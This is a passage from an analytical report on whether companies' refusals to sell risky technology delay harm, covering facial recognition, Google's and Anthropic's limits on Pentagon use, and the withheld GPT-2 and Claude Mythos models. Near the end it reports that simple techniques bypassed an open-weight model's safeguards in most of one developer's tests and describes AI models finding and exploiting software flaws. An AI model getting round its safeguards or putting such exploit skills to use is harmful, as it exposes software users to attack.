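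- **Staff.** Ton-That hired a couple of engineers. One helped to write the program that collected the pictures, and another worked on an algorithm derived from academic papers.
- **Money.** The investor Peter Thiel put in $200,000 at the start, and the company had raised about $7 million by the time of Hill's article.

Clearview offered police free trials and annual licences for as little as $2,000, and said that more than 600 agencies had started using its service within a year. Facebook, Google and others demanded that it stop scraping their sites, but its database kept growing. By 2024 Clearview was advertising more than 40 billion images, according to Reason (2024).

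It was not the first to sell such a search. Fortune (2016) reported that men were using FindFace, a Russian app, to track women. The app identified strangers from a phone photo by searching the profiles of one Russian social network. PimEyes, a search engine founded in Poland, lets anyone upload a photo of a face and see where else that face appears online.

| Replacement | Who could use it | First available | Time after May 2011 |
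|---|---|---|---|
| FindFace | Anyone, for one social network | Early 2016 | Nearly 5 years |
| PimEyes | Anyone | 2017 | About 6 years |
| Clearview | Mostly police | Winter of 2018–19 | About 7½ years |

Google's refusal did not cause all of this delay. In 2011 a small company would have struggled to match even a system that failed to recognize half the people it scanned. Once the published methods had improved, other companies offered replacements much sooner. PimEyes appeared in the same year as Facebook's demonstration with the baseball cap, and police were using Clearview less than two years after the demonstration.

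### The June 2020 decisions on police sales

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft sold software that compared faces in a customer's own collection of photographs. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, all three limited its sale within four days of each other. Researchers had already shown that some commercial face-analysis programs made far more errors on women with dark skin than on white men.

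| Company | Decision in June 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | Signed a £54.7 million contract in 2023 for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, with exceptions for groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children | Extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021 |
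| Microsoft | Promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" was in place | Wrote the ban into the terms of its cloud service; Congress has passed no such law |

Amazon and Microsoft therefore held back for much longer than would be expected if the replacement argument were right. IBM said its British contract was consistent with its promise because it did not count the system as general-purpose software. That is a narrow reading of a letter in which IBM's chief executive questioned whether police should use the technology at all.

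All three companies gave up little business. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, paid about $7 a month for its searches. Amazon and Microsoft also tied their decisions to legislation. Amazon hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to write rules, so the pause was partly a request for regulation, like the DNA companies' letter.

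The main suppliers to police kept selling facial recognition, so police did not have to wait for a replacement. These suppliers included NEC of Japan, Idemia of France and the American firms Rank One Computing and DataWorks Plus. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, after a search on a Michigan system that used algorithms from NEC and Rank One. If the three companies had made their decisions a year earlier, the system that misidentified him would have worked the same way.

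### Police use after 2020

There is no national count of police face searches in the United States, but the available evidence suggests that they have increased. Clearview said that 2,400 agencies were using its service by August 2020, four times its January figure. In 2023 Ton-That told the BBC that US police had run nearly a million searches with its service. These are the company's own numbers, and some agencies only took free trials, but the numbers make an overall fall in police use seem unlikely. Some cities banned police use, and the bans stopped officers there more directly than any supplier's decision, though New Orleans partly reversed its ban in 2022.

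Federal agencies are now important customers of Clearview. US immigration authorities have spent heavily on it, according to Cushing and Masnick on the technology site Techdirt. House Democrats have questioned 12 of the Department of Homeland Security's technology suppliers, including Clearview, about contracts, personal data and safeguards, according to International Business Times UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions* (2026). The Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations and issued a sole-source notice, meaning it planned to deal with only one supplier. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the bureau had already been using Clearview for months.

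Some of these searches do good. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) reports that an operation with a child protection group located 34 missing children and teenagers. A press release cannot show how many of them police would have found anyway, but the benefit is plausible, so withholding the technology can also harm people.

Courts have begun to deal with facial recognition errors. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that a man could sue the detective who had arrested him solely because of a face match, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). The newsletter also reported that London's Metropolitan Police was giving 100 officers phone-based facial recognition and that Merseyside Police would use government money to scan faces live in Liverpool.

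### What the law changed

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before Google's refusal. The law requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects someone's faceprint. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, for $1,000 if a company breaks the rules through negligence and $5,000 if it does so knowingly or recklessly. With millions of users, the sums become enormous. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a filing by lawyers suing the company, points out that Facebook paid $650 million over its photo-tagging feature. Facebook agreed to that settlement before it shut the feature down in 2021, so the shutdown was not purely voluntary.

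The same act limited whom Clearview could serve. Besides police, the company had given access to retailers, banks and wealthy acquaintances of its investors. After Illinois residents sued, Clearview said in May 2020 that it would cancel all non-government accounts. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including police, for five years.

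In 2025, a judge approved a settlement in a separate class action against Clearview. The company could not afford large damages, so the settlement gave the people in its database a claim to 23% of the company's value, then worth about $52 million, which means they now gain if Clearview sells more searches.

European regulators imposed larger penalties on Clearview but achieved less. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million when the company did not comply, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, for a total of about €96 million. Clearview has no office in the EU, and the privacy group noyb complained in 2025 that the company had ignored the EU's fines and orders. Sweden had more success in 2021, when it fined its own police force about €250,000 for using the service.

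Britain fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in 2022, and the case was still before the Court of Appeal in October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International told the court that serving foreign police does not exempt a company from British data law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview is more worried about losing its data than about the fine. It argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*), though a British court would still have to get the American company to obey such an order.

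Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security cameras. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, police need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or independent authority. The act sets weaker conditions for searching recorded footage. It can stop European police from using Clearview, but it gives regulators no easy way to stop a company in New York from copying Europeans' photos.

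### Meta's glasses

Facebook's parent company, Meta, decided against including face recognition in its first smart glasses in 2021, for technical and ethical reasons, but later changed course. Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that Meta hoped to launch a face recognition feature called Name Tag as early as 2026. Meta was considering whether the glasses should recognise only people connected to the wearer on its platforms or also strangers with public accounts on a site such as Instagram. People familiar with the plan said wearers would not be able to look up just anyone.

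Competition is part of the explanation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the feature to set the glasses apart, and Meta expected OpenAI and others to enter the market. Its partner EssilorLuxottica had sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, so Meta now had a valuable lead to protect. But the expected rivals had only teased their devices, so Meta was trying to get ahead rather than catch up. This situation resembles the one in the first payoff table above.

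Politics better explains the timing of Meta's planned launch. In an internal memo from May 2025, Meta planned to launch during a "dynamic political environment", when the groups most likely to attack it would be busy with other concerns. It had also weakened its internal privacy reviews that January. PimEyes was already open to the public when Meta turned the feature down in 2021, so if the existence of a replacement had been enough to change its mind, Meta could have acted years earlier.

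Meta says blind users want facial recognition in its glasses, which is a better reason to offer it than market share. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Bosworth as saying that their most common request is to know who is in the room. He added that they want to recognise people they know and are not asking for a global database. A version limited to friends who consent would meet that need without identifying strangers.

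Public opposition has slowed the plan. In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that parts of the unreleased system were already in Meta's phone app, which was on more than 50 million phones. Meta removed the code a day later, according to WIRED, and Quintin and Alajaji's *VICTORY* (2026) credited public outcry. TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses* reported that Meta said nothing had shipped and it had made no final decision. The retreat may be temporary, because Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* reported that Meta's licence for Rank One's software stayed active.

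The law may be a stronger obstacle. Meta has paid about $2 billion to settle face-data lawsuits in Illinois and Texas, and Texas opened an investigation into the glasses in May 2026. In March, senators asked Meta how it would get consent from every bystander, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). There is no practical way to get consent from every stranger the glasses scan, and Illinois law requires that consent in writing.

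### Delay, or a market left to the least careful

By declining to sell facial recognition, Google and Facebook largely left the police market to Clearview. Clearview collected pictures that more cautious companies would not have collected, and it sold searches before any court had considered whether that was legal. Google might have let people opt out or limited who could search. If so, Google's refusal left police with a more harmful seller, which is one way a refusal can backfire.

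But Google could have put face search on hundreds of millions of phones, rather than selling it to a few thousand police agencies. Neither Clearview nor PimEyes has anything like that reach. Michigan Public (2023) reported that PimEyes had drawn criticism as a tool for stalkers, and in 2024 two Harvard students used it with Meta's glasses to find strangers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. Anyone determined to identify a stranger can therefore probably do so, but most people still can't do it by glancing at someone on a train. Google's refusal delayed a specialist tool by a few years at most, but the mass-market version still hasn't arrived 15 years after Schmidt said that Google had the technology.

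It is unclear how much of that was due to conscience, since the companies also faced lawsuits and bad publicity. Governments differed in how they used the time. In 2016, two years before Clearview reached the police, the EU adopted a general data protection law that strictly limits the use of faceprints. The US Congress passed no comparable law, so the main American limits on Clearview came from a state law already in force when Schmidt spoke.

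## Military AI: Google's and Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use

In military AI, governments can be the ones seeking harmful uses and companies the ones trying to prevent them. The case for regulation usually assumes the reverse. Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 each refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its technology in certain ways. The Pentagon could pay other suppliers instead, and in Anthropic's case it also punished the refusal.

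### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Software would pick out objects such as vehicles and people, so analysts knew where to look. Google joined as a subcontractor and helped apply its machine-learning software to the footage. When the work became public in March 2018, Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses".

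In April more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. The signatories rejected the replacement argument, writing that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement did not make the project any less risky for Google, which stood to lose public trust and the ability to recruit. Because Google was competing for scarce AI researchers, the risk to recruitment created competitive pressure for restraint.

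In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. The direct cost was small for a company whose parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $137 billion in 2018. Executives had valued the contract at $9 million, although leaked emails mentioned at least $15 million and hopes that it would eventually bring in $250 million a year. In October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

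The Pentagon had nine months to find other suppliers before Google left. Anduril, a defence start-up, was already working on Maven by March 2019, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took on much of the project that year. Microsoft and Amazon received subcontracts together worth about $50 million. Both companies later stopped selling facial recognition to American police, so a company that limits its sales in one market may still replace a supplier that withdraws from another.

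Maven then grew well beyond what Google's staff had protested against. In February 2024 US forces used it to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google's withdrawal therefore prevented no identifiable military work, and there is no sign that it led the Pentagon to accept stricter terms from the new suppliers. It did start a public debate and was probably one reason the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, although the Pentagon can choose how far to follow them.

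### Google drops its weapons pledge

A few days after giving up Maven, Google published its AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

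Google removed the list of forbidden uses on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but did not rule out any particular use.

This is the replacement claim applied to countries, as in Sacks's objection to slowing down. It may explain why the United States should have military AI, but not why Google had to supply it when Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon already did. Commercial competition more directly explains why Google dropped its pledge. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic had both opened their models to American defence agencies that November. Google's staff had also lost some influence. In April 2024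 the company dismissed about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Five months after Google dropped the pledge, the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Google's pledge lasted almost seven years, longer than one would expect from the replacement argument. But Google gave up little for most of that time, because general-purpose AI models became useful to armed forces only towards the end. Google dropped the pledge soon after that.

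### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic never refused military work as a whole. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. By January 2026, the agencies' terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself selects and attacks targets.

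For a long time the Pentagon did not object to either limit. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it top secret clearance while both were in place. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two limits. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

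In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government, citing national security, would accept no restrictions.

An incident that month worsened the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that, according to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that this created doubt about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

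On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to the country and indispensable to it.

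Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic repeated that it supported every lawful national security use except the two in dispute. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The following day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

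### Two courts reach different answers

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on 27 August, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on 25 September.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
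| Was Anthropic a risk under that law? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after the designation |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The designation stands |

Lin found that the Pentagon had worked under the two limits for two years and raised a supply-chain risk only after the press reported the dispute. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a later version. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she stressed that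 the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) was more concerned about later versions of Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic's good intentions did not matter to the majority, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The Pentagon also could not avoid the problem by keeping an old version, since it needs AI systems that improve.

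Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The disagreement about the two laws is easier to resolve than the one about motive. The 2018 law applied in Washington is broader, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. On motive, both courts considered the same events. Lin had the stronger evidence for retaliation, because Hegseth and Trump attacked Anthropic's ideology and "arrogance" when they announced the penalties. But the Pentagon also had a plain contractual reason to stop buying from Anthropic, and it acted within a day of the company's final refusal.

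On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, since the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Washington designation stays in force in the meantime. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling too.

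### Who replaced Anthropic, and on what terms

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. Days before the deadline, xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon therefore did not have to wait for a rival to offer the same service.

Moving the work to other suppliers took much longer. In early March the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved by September, and that the Pentagon expected to move the rest by the end of that month. A supplier whose product is built into other systems therefore has more power to delay than its rivals' press releases suggest. Anthropic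 did not use that power. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and Claude remained in use during the move.

OpenAI also accepted all lawful uses, but its contract mentioned both issues on which Anthropic had refused to yield. According to the extracts OpenAI published, its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI would run the models in its own cloud with its own safety filters. A few days later, after public criticism, it added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

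Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff that soon leaked. Anthropic later apologised for the message. The criticism of the weapons clause is fair in one respect, because a limit that follows Pentagon policy gives no protection if the Pentagon changes its policy. The criticism is less fair to the technical safeguards. Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon existed only in the contract, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, while a company that runs the model in its own cloud can at least detect some forbidden uses.

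Google followed in April 2026 with a classified agreement covering "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports. Eight years after its staff forced it out of Maven, it was helping to replace another company that had refused. Under the reported terms, the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google could not veto lawful operations.

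### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

There is no evidence that Anthropic prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack. A Pentagon spokesman said during the dispute that the Pentagon had no interest in either use. If that was true, there was nothing to prevent yet, and the two sides were arguing about who would control future uses. Even if the Pentagon did want to use AI in these ways, it could turn to xAI instead of Anthropic.

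Anthropic's refusal probably affected its rivals' terms. OpenAI and Google both ended up with wording about the two disputed uses, even though the Pentagon had demanded contracts without restrictions. OpenAI strengthened its wording under public pressure, and there would have been little of that pressure without Anthropic's example. This is a weak form of the race to the top, since the rivals' terms address the same uses as Anthropic's limits but don't give the companies the same right to insist on them.

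The government's response may outweigh this gain. In June, Constantin reports, a presidential memo barred AI vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on without prior approval. The Washington ruling goes further. Under it, a supplier can be designated a security risk for openly enforcing its terms. Henderson pointed out that the company expected to replace Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors. CCIA has an interest, having supported Anthropic in court, but the risk it describes follows directly from the majority's reasoning. A company that wants to limit military uses now has good reason to set those limits before signing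 a contract, or not to sell to the Pentagon at all.

Anthropic got more public attention and support than Google's staff had in 2018. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former military leaders and civil liberties groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after the break. Glover's point about spirals applies here, because a prominent company's refusal gave people at its rivals a reason to speak up, but it did not lead their employers to refuse the Pentagon's business.

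The cost to Anthropic was far higher than the cost to Google. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In the California case, the company instead forecast that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked what the designation meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

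These are Anthropic's own figures, and the worst did not happen because Lin suspended the measures in March. The government noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen since then. It also kept seeking Anthropic's help, and news reports in April said that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using Mythos, the company's newest model. Even so, a customer with the powers of a state can do more than the appeals court suggested when it described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In the earlier models of competition, a company that holds back loses sales to its rivals. An ordinary customer can only take its business elsewhere, but the government tried to stop other customers from dealing with Anthropic, and in June it separately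 ordered the company to suspend two models.

The penalties also raise a question about the replacement argument, because the Pentagon did not need to threaten Anthropic if rivals could simply take its place. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point in court, saying that the government could just not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. The Pentagon's best answer is that contractors had built Claude into their own products, so ending its own purchases would not have removed Claude from military systems. That could justify excluding Claude from those systems, but not forbidding contractors to use it for unrelated civilian work. The wider restriction makes sense mainly as a warning to other companies, which the Pentagon apparently thought might adopt similar limits.

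### Who should decide lawful military uses

The government argues that decisions about national defence belong to the elected president and Congress rather than to an unelected executive such as Amodei, whether or not Anthropic's limits were wise. A company that can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid something its country badly needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The appeals court majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

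Anthropic accepts much of this. It says that operational decisions belong to the military and that its own limits cover broad categories of use, agreed in advance. But Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If so, the government had reason to object, since no commander should have to call a supplier during an attack. Limits without exceptions would avoid that problem, but the Pentagon rejected those too.

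The principle that elected officials should decide is also of limited help, because they have not decided. Congress has passed no law specifying how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. The main rule is a 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can change it. More laws cover surveillance, but they leave large gaps. Government agencies can buy Americans' location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine those records into detailed profiles of millions of people. Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore gives the Pentagon much of the power to set its own limits in both areas.

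Amodei said in an interview that Congress should set the limits because the technology is outpacing the law (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied it, so how quickly OpenAI replaced Anthropic would matter much less. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military and national security systems, as Constantin notes, so a European company that refused a military use would also have to rely on its contract.

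## AI models held back from release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Google and Anthropic tried to limit what one powerful customer could do with their technology, and the customer turned to other suppliers. A developer can also withhold a new model from almost everyone until it has better safeguards or the likely victims have had time to prepare. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

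### GPT-2 and machine-written text

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in a matching style. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It published a paper on the method and a version about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full model and the training data and code. OpenAI knew that other laboratories could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would give people time to study the risks and discuss what developers should publish.

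OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a full-sized copy on 22 August, six months after the announcement. They had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his own copy in July but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He worried that ignoring OpenAI's request would make it harder for developers to hold back a really dangerous model later. OpenAI's restraint had spread to Leahy, broadly in line with Glover's spirals, but it took only one other team to make a full-sized model public before OpenAI did.

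In November OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss misusing the model, but they did not appear to have the means. But researchers showed that misuse was possible. In October Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write about a thousand comments for a US government consultation on a health programme in Idaho. His comments made up more than half of all those submitted, and he then withdrew them.

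The full model was also only slightly more convincing than what OpenAI had already released. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text, it scored 6.91 out of 10, while the August version scored 6.72 and the May version 6.07. The six-month delay therefore probably prevented little harm. Nobody could use the time to make readers immune to convincing text, either. OpenAI built software that detected the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but thought this was too unreliable to use alone.

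OpenAI lost little by withholding GPT-2, since it had no product to sell yet. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and they could not check its claims without the model. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through its own servers, which let it charge for access and cut off users who broke its rules.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

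Amodei was one of the GPT-2 paper's six authors. Seven years later his company, Anthropic, announced Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available, and this time the danger was much more concrete. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers repaired both before Anthropic described them.

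On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source groups.

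For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. It reveals nothing about the flaw, but Anthropic can later use it to prove what it knew and when. Szilard's 1939 plan used the submission dates of unpublished papers for the same purpose.

General customers had to wait nine weeks, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Anyone could then buy access, except during a few weeks when the US government made Anthropic withdraw it. On the same day as Fable 5, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved users only. In October it replaced Glasswing with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

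Anthropic gave up sales during those nine weeks, but it also got a lot of attention for having a model too dangerous to sell. That attention gave sceptics a reason to suspect the company of exaggerating the danger, as they had with GPT-2.

### How far ahead Mythos was

The suspicion was mostly wrong about the model's skill at exploiting flaws, which means turning known flaws into working attacks, and partly right about its skill at finding them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an assessment by the independent research group Epoch AI, considered the two skills separately. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index that mainly measures exploitation. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

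The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing paid for far more searching than usual, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used several AI tools on it before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

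Epoch AI concluded that the model was better at finding flaws probably because it judged more accurately which were serious and raised fewer false alarms. That is still useful, because people have to check each report before anyone writes a repair. Attackers lost more than defenders from not having the model's strongest skill, building full attacks, because defenders can repair a flaw without one.

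### How soon rivals caught up

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, called Mythos Preview a step up over earlier models. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By 30 April, AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could complete the attack in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

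That result made the two models look closer than they were. Two weeks later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing's members were using this newer version, while some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used an older one.

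In June OpenAI improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, and made it refuse fewer requests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model beat Mythos 5 on key tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic both required organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | Time after 7 April | Who could use it |
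|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (nearly as capable as the early Mythos version) | About 3 weeks | General customers, with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 months | General customers, with safeguards |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | About 2½ months | Registered organisations |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 4–5 months | Anyone, as an open-weight model |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 7 months | Anyone, as an open-weight model |

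A company that wanted to check its own software had a fair substitute for Mythos from OpenAI within weeks. An attacker had to wait longer, because OpenAI could refuse requests and close accounts. For preventing misuse, the date that matters is therefore when a comparable model becomes available without safeguards that its developer can enforce.

Anthropic thinks that date came with GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64–100% of Anthropic's simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison. But SaferAI, a non-profit, had found a similar weakness in the previous model, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier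 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that model refused none of the risky security and biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

### The open-weight lag

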